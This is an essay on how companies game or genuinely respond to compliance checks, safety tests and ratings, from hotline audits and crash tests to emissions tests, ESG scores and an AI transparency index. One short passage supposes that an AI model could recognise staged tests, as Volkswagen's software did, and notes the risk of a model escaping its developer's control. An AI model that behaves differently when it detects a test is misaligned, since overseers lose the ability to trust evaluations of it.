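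These results count against the view that most hotlines are just for show. The published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), has the same main findings: obstacles at a fifth of companies and no timely response from about a tenth.

A prompt reply can still be bad advice. Of the 46 companies that gave a direct answer about the parking lot, about half approved the request. One thought granting it would make the company a good steward to its community, while another said its anti-bribery policy specifically prohibited it. Some companies described the delayed invoices as financial fraud and others as ordinary cash management. Either answer could be right, because Soltes deliberately left unclear whether the company had already recorded the expense.

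Soltes found little that predicted a good response. The type of concern, the company's size, age, growth, past violations and employee ratings, and an estimate of weaknesses in its financial controls together explained only about 3% of the variation in response time. The clearest result was that, for the invoices, a reply signed by a named person had an 18% chance of treating the matter as serious, compared with 4% for an unsigned one. People who sign their replies may think more carefully about them, or companies may pass concerns they already consider serious to a senior person, who signs the reply.

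Other patterns were weaker or harder to explain. Companies likely to have weak financial controls were somewhat more willing to approve the parking request, but that result is based on only 46 answers. Yet these companies were less likely to have obstacles on their hotlines or to ignore the two financial concerns. Soltes suggests that companies with strong controls may use their hotlines less and so fail to notice when the hotlines break. Some of the patterns could also be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

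The wording of companies' codes of conduct was more revealing. Thirteen percent of companies discouraged anonymous reports, for instance by encouraging callers to identify themselves. Companies with likely control weaknesses were more likely to do this, and the estimated probability rose from 10% for a company with one recent violation to 17% for a company with three. These companies may want names so they can investigate faster, but asking for names could deter the people who know most about their problems.

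### The ethics and limits of fake reports

Harvard's ethics board decided that the study did not count as research on human subjects because the messages went to companies, though people still had to read and answer them. The university's lawyers worried about fraudulent misrepresentation, so Soltes asked hypothetical questions, using words like "suppose", and agreed to keep the companies' names secret. If a form required him to say who he was, he selected "employee" and added that he did not want to give his real position. This approach may have reduced the legal risk, but it still let companies believe that the concern came from their own staff.

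The deception was partly justified, because a company that knew about the test could have prepared for it. It probably did little harm to each company, but if many researchers copied the method, investigators would waste more time and might start to doubt genuine reports. A message about a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally could also cast suspicion on an innocent person.

The secrecy also prevents outsiders, such as job applicants, from finding out which companies ignored the messages. They can learn only how hotlines perform in general. Smaller companies, which Soltes left out, may do worse because they are less likely to have compliance staff.

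The main limitation is that Soltes could see companies' replies but not whether they investigated a concern properly. An audit manager at the security company ADT wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. A polite reply within five days would not have revealed that failure. Callers reported one scheme more than seven times over two years, and it cost the company more than $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

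### How a list of questions became a checklist

In 2015 the Justice Department hired its first compliance expert, Hui Chen, to help prosecutors judge companies' programs. In February 2017 it published the questions prosecutors would ask. The department warned that the questions were neither a checklist nor a formula, and it did not say what a good answer would be. According to Soltes, many law firms still treated the list as a handbook, and many companies believed that adequate answers would prove their programs effective.

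The department has revised the document several times. A comparison of two later editions on the website of the law firm Foley, *Redline Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024), shows three broader questions that prosecutors should ask:

1. Is the program well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority?
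3. Does it work in practice?

The September 2024 revision added expectations about how companies use data, fund compliance and protect whistleblowers, according to Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). The revision also covers risks from new technology. The law firm Miller & Chevalier quotes a new question about how a company assesses the impact of technologies such as AI on its ability to obey criminal law.

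Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors consider a company's program as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide whether to bring charges. That gives the company a reason to fix its program after a crime, but also time to prepare its answers to prosecutors' questions.

An industry now helps companies with those answers. Good, Dunn and Wykowska (2024), in *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, recommend that companies use the DOJ document to assess how prosecutors might judge them. The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* says the document has "talismanic significance". The compliance firm Ethisphere, in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, compares the 2024 changes with its data on the "World's Most Ethical Companies" and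 promotes its help with implementing the changes.

Preparing for prosecutors' questions isn't always gaming. A company that opens a working hotline because prosecutors ask about hotlines has improved its practice. The problem arises when a weak answer seems to satisfy the question. For example, a company asked how it measures its training may report a completion rate.

Companies copy one another when prosecutors ask vague questions about compliance programs, but precise questions give them a target. At a 2017 conference, a compliance officer from a financial firm that had faced Justice Department sanctions said she had asked the department about a shorter, revised training course and was told only that the training had to be effective. Soltes suggests that prosecutors explain how to test a program, for example by comparing what staff know before and after a course, without ruling on whether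 a particular program passes. That would at least make it harder for companies to present completion rates as evidence that training works.

AI companies now face similar questions. On 3 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced guidance for prosecutors on compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence" (*Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*, 2026). Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance programs* (2026) says this is the department's term for advanced AI.

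### What companies and monitors have found

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose work includes setting standards on bribery, published *Companies’ assessments of anti-corruption compliance* in 2025. The report examined how companies judge their own anti-bribery programs. Root Martinez, the project's lead consultant, and Carrasco write in *A Reflection on the OECD’s Report (Part I)* that many companies did not share the indicators they used, and that those that did share them mainly measured activities.

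Companies told the OECD that they based their programs on standards from prosecutors and anti-corruption agencies in the United States, France and Britain. Many wanted mainly to avoid penalties and damage to their reputations. Root Martinez and Carrasco warn that a company with this motive may treat each reported problem as a failure, which discourages employees from reporting the next one. With fewer reports, the company's figures would improve, but it would learn less about its own misconduct.

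The OECD report describes a project in which one company attributed 15–18% of the variation in business performance to effective and efficient compliance. This is weak evidence that compliance programs improve performance, since well-managed companies may have both better programs and better results. It also doesn't show whether the programs reduced bribery.

To reduce bias, the report also recommends surveys that ask employees to respond to specific scenarios. These may help when people are reluctant to describe their own conduct, but they can't capture the views of employees who don't respond. NYU's *A Reflection on the OECD’s Report (Part II)* (2025) notes that few governments have adopted clear, consistent standards for assessing programs.

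A monitor is an independent person who supervises a company's reforms, often as part of a deal to postpone prosecution. Monitors can examine records that outsiders never see, so they should be able to learn more. Soltes thinks they are well placed to introduce rigorous tests because they often help to redesign the compliance program.

Soltes's hotline study offers only slight evidence on whether monitors succeed. Companies with recent criminal violations were more likely to have obstacles on their hotlines, and Soltes concludes that monitors and prosecutors don't always secure a working program. But only about ten of the 250 companies had such a violation. The result was marginally significant, and it disappeared when he counted only the most serious obstacles. He also did not separate companies that had a monitor from those that did not.

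### Which tests need inside access?

| Test | Who could run it |
|---|---|
| Read what the code of conduct says about anonymous reports | Anyone, if the code is public |
| Try the hotline's phone number and web links | Anyone, if the company publishes them |
| Send a test concern and assess the reply | An outsider who accepts the legal and ethical risks, or an auditor with the company's permission |
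| Test employees before and after training | The company, or a monitor or auditor with access to staff |
| Compare penalties for similar violations | Someone with complete disciplinary records |
| Follow a hotline report through to its outcome | Someone with the original report and the investigation file |

Soltes recommends that the FBI test a company's hotline by calling it before prosecutors decide on charges. A company that expected such a call would have to make sure its hotline worked, so preparing for the test would improve the hotline. That makes the test harder to game than a training completion rate. But the company could still answer every call politely without investigating any of the complaints.

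To catch that, an investigator would need records the company did not write. Outside providers ran about 90% of the phone hotlines in Soltes's study, so they may hold a separate copy of what callers reported. An auditor could check that copy for allegations missing from the company's own list of violations.

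## What do crash tests, emissions tests and injury counts show?

Carmakers and industrial companies have been judged on crash tests, emissions tests and injury counts for decades, and many have improved their results by more than they improved actual safety or emissions. These results still look harder to fake than policies and training records, because better-written documents don't help a company when a rater crashes the car, measures the exhaust or counts the injured.

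### Crash tests and the front passenger

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that car insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a test for small-overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of a car hits an object such as a tree. In the test, the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Most of the car's main front structure misses the barrier, so the cabin has to withstand much of the force. IIHS measures how far the wreckage pushes into the cabin and what happens to a dummy in the driver's seat.

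At first, only about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. To find out whether the front passenger had benefited too, IIHS engineers repeated the crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger.

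| Model | Passenger-side result | What the engineers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar damage on both sides |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Similar damage, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more damage than on the driver's side |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same on both sides, but the cabin held up much less well |
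| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same on both sides, but the cabin held up much less well |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Wreckage came 10 inches further into the cabin, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Wreckage came 13 inches further into the cabin, and the door opened |

Some of these differences have innocent causes, since no two crashes are identical and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But these causes can't explain the RAV4's result, because the car did well when IIHS crashed its passenger's side in an older test with a 40% overlap. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car, so a carmaker that sells the same model worldwide has to protect both sides. In contrast, only IIHS ran the small-overlap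 test, and it did so only on the left side.

Whether this was gaming depends on what the rating meant. IIHS said publicly that it tested the driver's side, and it had encouraged carmakers to fix that side first if this helped them improve more models quickly. The extra steel protected real drivers. But a buyer who assumed that a good rating also covered the front passenger would have been wrong about six of the seven SUVs.

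IIHS warned in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and began doing so the following year. It also made a good or acceptable passenger rating a condition of its top award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten of the 13 cars in the first round were rated good and none had a seriously weak structure. Because these were midsize cars, the results aren't directly comparable with those for small SUVs. Some carmakers were slower to respond. Fortune (2018) reported that Ford had reinforced the driver's side of its Escape SUV but not the passenger's side. According to The Detroit Bureau, Ford responded that safety was among its highest priorities and that the Escape had five stars from the US government, whose tests did not include a small-overlap crash.

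By 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. The improvement seems to have saved lives. In IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjustment for vehicle type and weight and the driver's age and sex. For acceptable-rated vehicles, the figure was 11%. IIHS was judging its own test, and vehicles with better ratings may have been safer in other ways too. But police records don't show which crashes were small-overlap ones, so the study counted every frontal crash, and the benefit is probably larger in the crashes the test imitates.

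The same thing then happened with the back seat. Since 1995, the 40% overlap test had used a single dummy, in the driver's seat. IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver in 2022. *Only Two Small SUVs Earn Good Crash Rating In Updated IIHS Test* (Bruce, 2022) reported that just two of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating. Each time, carmakers had done most to protect the seat with the dummy in it. IIHS could correct this because it kept studying real crashes to see who was still getting hurt.

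### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

European fuel tests went wrong on a larger scale. Laboratories measured a car's fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions by running it on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Until 2007 the results mattered mainly for advertising and labels. The European Union then announced a limit on the average emissions of the cars each company sold, and several countries began to tax cars by their official emissions. No carmaker met the limit when it was announced, and without changes they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

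Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel ratings with how much fuel they used on the road. Their data came from a Dutch company whose payment cards employees use to buy fuel for company cars, and covered 24 million fill-ups by about 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. They divided the litres bought at each fill-up by the distance driven since the previous one. The gap is the percentage by which this figure exceeds the official rating, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 km that actually uses 6 has a gap of 50%.

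The gap between official and real fuel use was about 12% for the oldest cars and almost 55% for models released in 2014. Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to under 4 for 2014 models, while real fuel use fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 between 2008 and 2014. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false, and they attribute the gap's growth to gaming.

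Reynaert and Sallee never saw a carmaker prepare a car for a test, so their conclusion rests mainly on timing. The evidence is still fairly strong. They compared older and newer models that people were driving in the same month, which rules out traffic, weather and fuel prices as explanations. People might drive more carelessly when fuel costs them less, but then the gap between tested and actual fuel use should have grown fastest for diesels, which use less fuel, and it didn't. Company-car drivers may well burn more fuel than others, but that would affect the size of the gap more than its growth. The study had no comparison group, because the rules reached every carmaker at about the same time. Controlling for the age of the cars also reduced the estimated growth, from about 41 percentage points to 34.

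According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024), official emissions of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars fell from 146 to 118 grams of CO2 per kilometre between 2009 and 2022. Records that German drivers kept of their own fuel use imply a fall from 172 to 162 grams. Only ten of the 28 grams saved in the laboratory were therefore saved on the road, so about 64% of the official improvement was missing, almost the same share as in the Dutch data.

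Carmakers could legally get a better result by taping over the gaps around doors, taking off the side mirrors and overinflating the tyres. *Vehicle emissions testing*, by the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the British government, adds that they could bake or shave the tyres to reduce friction and leave out heavy equipment such as the stereo. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that such tricks accounted for 5 percentage points of the gap in 2002 and 24 points in 2014. It attributes another 3 points in 2014 to technology that saves more fuel in the test than on the road, and about 8 to testing cars with equipment such as air conditioning switched off. By this estimate, the tricks made up about two-thirds of the gap.

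Car buyers may not have lost out overall. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers who believed the official ratings sometimes chose the wrong car, but gaming also made it cheaper for carmakers to meet the limit, which kept prices down. Buyers saved more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing the wrong car. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions, and Reynaert and Sallee value it at $1.2 billion a year across Europe. They also estimate that the regulation roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

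### Volkswagen's step into fraud

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had this "defeat device". Volkswagen broke the law, hid what its cars were doing and misled the regulators who asked about it, whereas carmakers that taped over door gaps exploited loose rules. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

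Readers can't tell from the size of a gap which kind of conduct caused it. Volkswagen's fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, but Renault, Toyota and Ford had the widest gaps in the Dutch data on fuel ratings. The fraud came to light because researchers working for the ICCT measured emissions from diesel cars while driving them on ordinary roads, and regulators then pressed Volkswagen to explain the results.

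### What changed when Europe measured real driving

The EU began to replace its laboratory test in 2017 with a stricter one that better resembles normal driving. The ICCT paper *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions peaked at about 37% for cars registered in 2016 and was about 8% in 2018 under the new test. Most of this drop came from more realistic official figures rather than cleaner cars, since the ICCT assumes that the same car gets a figure about 21% higher under the new test.

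The gap then started to grow again, as the Committee on Climate Change had predicted before the new test was introduced. ICCT researchers put it at 14% for cars registered in 2022. More recently, Díaz and colleagues analysed German drivers' records and found a smaller gap, 11–12% for 2021 to 2023, which was also growing.

Before 2017 the Committee had recommended testing cars on the road and picking them at random after sale, which the ICCT thought could bring the gap down to 8%. The EU introduced road tests for air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, but kept basing its CO2 limits on laboratory figures. It also made carmakers fit every new car from 2021 with a meter that records its lifetime fuel use. According to the European Commission, national authorities must also check official figures by testing cars already in use.

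These meters give a much better view of real driving than fuel cards or volunteers' records. Díaz and colleagues analysed almost eight million cars and found that petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars registered in 2021 emitted 18% more than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19% more. For plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a charged battery or fuel, the gap was 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for those registered in 2023, which means the 2023 cars emitted about five times their official figure.

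Plug-in hybrids emit more than their official ratings mainly because the official calculation assumes people drive them on electricity much more than they do. This gap exists even when nobody tampers with a car. A carmaker can meet its emissions limit by selling more plug-in hybrids, whether or not buyers ever charge them. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, and carmakers want it to cancel the change, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

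The emissions limits still did some good. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of all new cars fell by 28%, and Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Almost all of the real reduction came from battery-electric cars. Among cars with an engine, real emissions fell by only 1%, although the official figure fell by 16%. A battery-electric car has no exhaust in the laboratory or on the road, so the test can't exaggerate the reduction a carmaker achieves by selling one.

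The EU hasn't yet tied carmakers' limits to the meter readings. It is considering a rule that would tighten a company's limit if its gap grew, which would give carmakers a reason to want low readings. A meter that covers a car's whole life is harder to game than a short test on rollers, but under that rule the EU would need another way to check that the meters were accurate.

### Injury rates and luck

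Injury counts cover everyday work rather than a staged test. The usual measure in the United States is the total recordable incident rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. About 100 full-time employees work that many hours in a year, so a rate of 1 means roughly one in 100 had a recordable injury or illness. An injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid, makes the person lose consciousness, or forces them to miss work, do lighter work or change jobs. Companies use the rate to choose contractors and judge managers, and it can affect their insurance premiums.

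In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) show that for most companies the injury rate mainly reflects luck. They assume every hour of work carries the same tiny chance of an injury. If a company with 100 workers has a true rate of 1, it has a 37% chance of no injuries in a given year, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and about an 8% chance of more. Its recorded rate could double or fall to zero without any change in safety practice.

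Larger companies have the same problem to a lesser degree. In one of Hallowell and colleagues' examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours reports a rate of 1.4, and another with 24 injuries in six million hours reports 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19). If both companies were equally safe, the smaller one would still look at least this much worse about 13% of the time. To estimate a rate of 1 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people. Injuries may also come in clusters, which would make the rate even less reliable.

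Hallowell and colleagues examined 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They found that 96–98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that it took at least 100 months of data to predict a company's future rate reasonably well. They also found no association between the rate and deaths, but that result is less certain than they make it sound. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so ten companies might not have had enough of them to reveal a modest link.

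Injury rates are already noisy, and bonuses encourage people to game them. If a team loses its bonus when anyone has a recordable injury, an injured worker and the people around them have a reason to keep quiet. A company with 100 workers and two injuries can halve its injury rate by leaving one out.

The definition also lets managers improve the rate without lying. Under US rules, a cut closed with adhesive strips counts as first aid, but one that needs stitches must be recorded. A manager who steers a worker towards the strips improves the rate without making the workplace safer. Exponent (2023), a consultancy, lists both under-reporting and this kind of "case management" among the measure's faults. It is hard to know how common either is, because company records leave out unreported injuries.

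### Why a low injury rate missed the danger at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP then commissioned an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel's report, published in January 2007, distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls and cuts) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). BP had improved its injury rates, and its managers had wrongly taken this as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

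An accurate injury rate can still miss this kind of danger because most injuries have different causes. Handrails, boots and careful supervision prevent most falls, but they don't fix a faulty alarm like the one at Texas City that failed to warn of liquid rising in a tower. A cut that needs four stitches also adds as much to the rate as a death, while a leak that doesn't ignite adds nothing. A manager who wants a lower rate will therefore do better by preventing cuts than by repairing alarms, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of rewarded and unrewarded tasks predicts.

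The Baker panel saw no sign that anyone at BP had acted in bad faith. Texas City is evidence that an indicator can be a poor guide to actual practice, but not that BP gamed its injury rate. The panel recommended that BP track process safety separately, using measures that could reveal problems before an explosion.

### Catastrophic AI risk has no track record

AI developers can count frequent harms, such as harmful answers that users report, and a fall in the count may be real progress. But such a fall would be weak evidence of how likely it is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, because the safeguards against those dangers are largely different.

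Outsiders would also learn little from a clean record. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 1% chance. After five years, the careless developer would still have a 77% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on staged tests, which a model might recognise, as Volkswagen's software did. They could also ask about the condition of the safeguards, such as how long a developer leaves a known weakness unrepaired.

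## When have ratings led to real improvement?

The IIHS crash ratings led carmakers to build safer cars, although many strengthened the driver's side first. Researchers have looked for similar progress among polluting companies, restaurants and hospitals. The most convincing studies use an audit measure, a second, unrewarded measure of the same practice. If a restaurant's hygiene grade goes up and fewer of its customers fall ill, its kitchen has probably become cleaner.

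### Polluters with poor grades

KLD, an American rating agency now part of MSCI, began rating large companies' social and environmental conduct in the early 1990s. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, examined several hundred companies around the time KLD expanded its coverage and graded many of them for the first time. KLD chose when to expand, so the date of a company's first grade had little to do with the company's environmental plans.

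Chatterji and Toffel tracked the companies' toxic emissions in US government data. Companies whose first grade was poor later improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from companies that could cut emissions cheaply and from those in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from a better reputation. A later study by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, described in Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, had a similar result. They measured the pounds of toxic chemicals that companies released in industries such as mining, chemicals and electricity. Companies with poor KLD ratings tended to cut emissions more than those with good ratings or none.

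This may be partly because KLD listed a company's environmental "concerns" separately from its "strengths". Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, but the strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations of environmental rules. A company with a poor grade therefore had a real problem that a new policy document would not have fixed.

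This evidence is weaker because KLD counted high toxic emissions as a concern, so reporting lower emissions could help a company's grade, and companies estimate their own emissions for the government. A company that KLD happened to grade after an unusually dirty year would also probably have improved anyway. Still, the improvement was in pollution itself, which is what investors wanted the grade to reflect.

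### When a good grade made things worse

KLD also rated charitable giving, calling companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. It hoped the label would encourage other companies to give more. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report that the companies KLD called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and that the other companies did not respond.

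Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared the label would make them look careless with shareholders' money. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, but only later. The two groups' giving had differed for many years before KLD rated it, so the generous companies were probably not returning to normal after a few unusual years.

Another possible explanation is that some companies learned how little they could give and still keep the label. The average after the cut was close to KLD's threshold, and a threshold gives companies no reason to exceed it, whatever their shareholders think of charity.

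### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing each restaurant's grade from its latest health inspection. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Customers paid attention to the grades, and revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, but fell by 1% at those with a C.

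Higher restaurant grades alone are weak evidence of improvement, because an inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may round up a borderline score. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie therefore used hospital admissions for foodborne illness as an independent check. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that the grades had reduced these admissions by 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the drop, so the restaurants themselves seemed to have improved. Simon, Leslie and colleagues later estimated a smaller reduction of 13.1% in the first year, which lasted for the next two years.

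The 20% figure has not held up well, though it became a popular argument for simple public grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness there was likely to fall faster than in the rest of California even without the grades. When they ran the same test on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

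The outbreak probably distorted the 13.1% estimate too, since it covers the same years. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the hospital data are no longer good evidence that they did, because even a good audit measure can mislead if the comparison group has a different history.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing individual hospitals' and surgeons' death rates for heart bypass surgery. These report cards adjusted for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that the adjustment misses.

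Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and ten who each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the ten high-risk patients, it falls to 2%. The surgeon will then look more skilled unless the risk adjustment fully accounts for the change in patients.

To find out whether this was happening, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country, using records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance program. It also looked at everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was included in this group.

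After the report cards were introduced, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier bypass patients than before, relative to surgeons elsewhere. They operated on more people overall, but the extra operations went to healthier patients. One clear benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. Even so, Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards raised costs and led to worse health, particularly among sicker patients, at least in the short run.

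Publishing the death rates left some patients worse off, which is a more serious failure than a cosmetic policy. In the study, the surgeons' motives are inferred from who received surgery, and some surgeons may have sincerely decided that an operation was too risky.

### What companies did when Refinitiv cut their scores

Until April 2020, the ESG rater Refinitiv gave companies half marks on many questions they had not publicly answered. It then began giving them zero for those questions. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) compares the scores of 6,149 companies, downloaded before and after the change. Scores for the same year fell by 7.8 points on average, and by as much as 25 for some companies, although the companies had done nothing different.

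The companies that lost the most points then responded by reporting more. Among those that lost more than ten points, the share with a sustainability report rose from about 40% to more than 80% within two years, and the share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. Their scores also improved at S&P Global, another rater, which had not made the same change. This is weak evidence that their conduct improved, because both raters use much of the same published information.

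Carbon emissions are a better check, and Kiesel and Schnitzler found no matching improvement in them. The companies that most reduced their emissions relative to revenue were those whose scores Refinitiv had raised. These companies started with higher emissions, and most already published sustainability reports. Cutting emissions also takes longer than writing a report, so a few years of data may not rule out later progress.

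It is also unclear how much of the new reporting was a response to Refinitiv. The same companies had started to catch up in 2019, before the change, and their scores did not rise faster in 2020, so Refinitiv may have been following a trend. However, Kiesel and Schnitzler cite interview research that supports the distinction between reporting and conduct. It found that 18 Italian companies had mainly improved what they disclosed. Companies seem to have met Sustainalytics' criteria in a similar way, by adopting new policies.

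### Three editions of an AI transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best record of how AI developers respond to repeated scoring. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company publishes, such as the size of its training data or its risk test results.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
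| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of information | Researchers' searches | Companies' own reports | Seven companies' own reports; researchers' searches for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Most of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators while they took part, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. Several companies explained that they used no outside workers to produce training data. OpenAI gained a single point after explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because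 it was inaccurate.

The researchers' request for information may have mattered more than the low scores companies received in 2023. The six companies new to the index averaged 57.5 in 2024, only one point less than the eight it had already scored. If earlier scores had been the main cause of improvement, those eight should have been further ahead. The comparison is rough, because the new companies could read the first edition and prepare.

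The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes as a decline in transparency. The paper acknowledges that the companies, indicators and reporting methods all changed at once, but the published scores can be used to separate some of these effects. Five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and the four that replaced them averaged about 22. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only six points, from 55 to 49. Among the seven of these that wrote their own reports both times, it fell from 56 to 54, even though many indicators had become stricter.

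Some companies' scores changed much more. IBM's rose from 64 to 95, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Some companies also withheld information they had shared for an earlier edition. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the carbon emissions from training.

A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote, mainly because a company can add information nobody else could find. But they also did somewhat better on six items that are public by nature, such as downloadable models, so they may be more open in general. After seeing their first scores in 2025, companies clarified or added information, and the average rose by almost ten points.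 Unlike in Sustainalytics's similar feedback stage, the public can read what the companies added.

The index can lead to disclosures that matter for safety. Many American developers had promised the White House that they would protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were keeping this promise, according to earlier research cited by Wan and colleagues. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and some did so for the first time in response to the index.

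A company's description of its safety measures does not show that they work. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 between the index's first two editions, but both scores were for the same model, Jurassic-2, which had not become any safer. A company can also earn the point for publishing risk tests whether the results are reassuring or alarming. These gains were real improvements in disclosure, which is what the index measures. They would mislead only someone who read the index as a safety rating, which is what FLI's letter grades are meant to be.

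Disclosure can still help outsiders judge safety if it is detailed enough for them to check. In 2025, four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

The index's December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. If scores rise in the next one, the index may not be the cause, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

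### What separates the successes from the failures

Of the conditions that might lead companies to respond to a rating, a low starting grade has the best evidence. Poorly graded polluters cut their emissions the most, and the companies that lost the most points from Refinitiv caught up the most on reporting. AI21 Labs and Amazon were near the bottom of the transparency index in 2023 and gained 50 and 29 points the following year. But low scorers also have more room to rise, and the companies that KLD did not call generous ignored the rating. A low grade also does not determine whether a company will respond with better conduct or with more documents.

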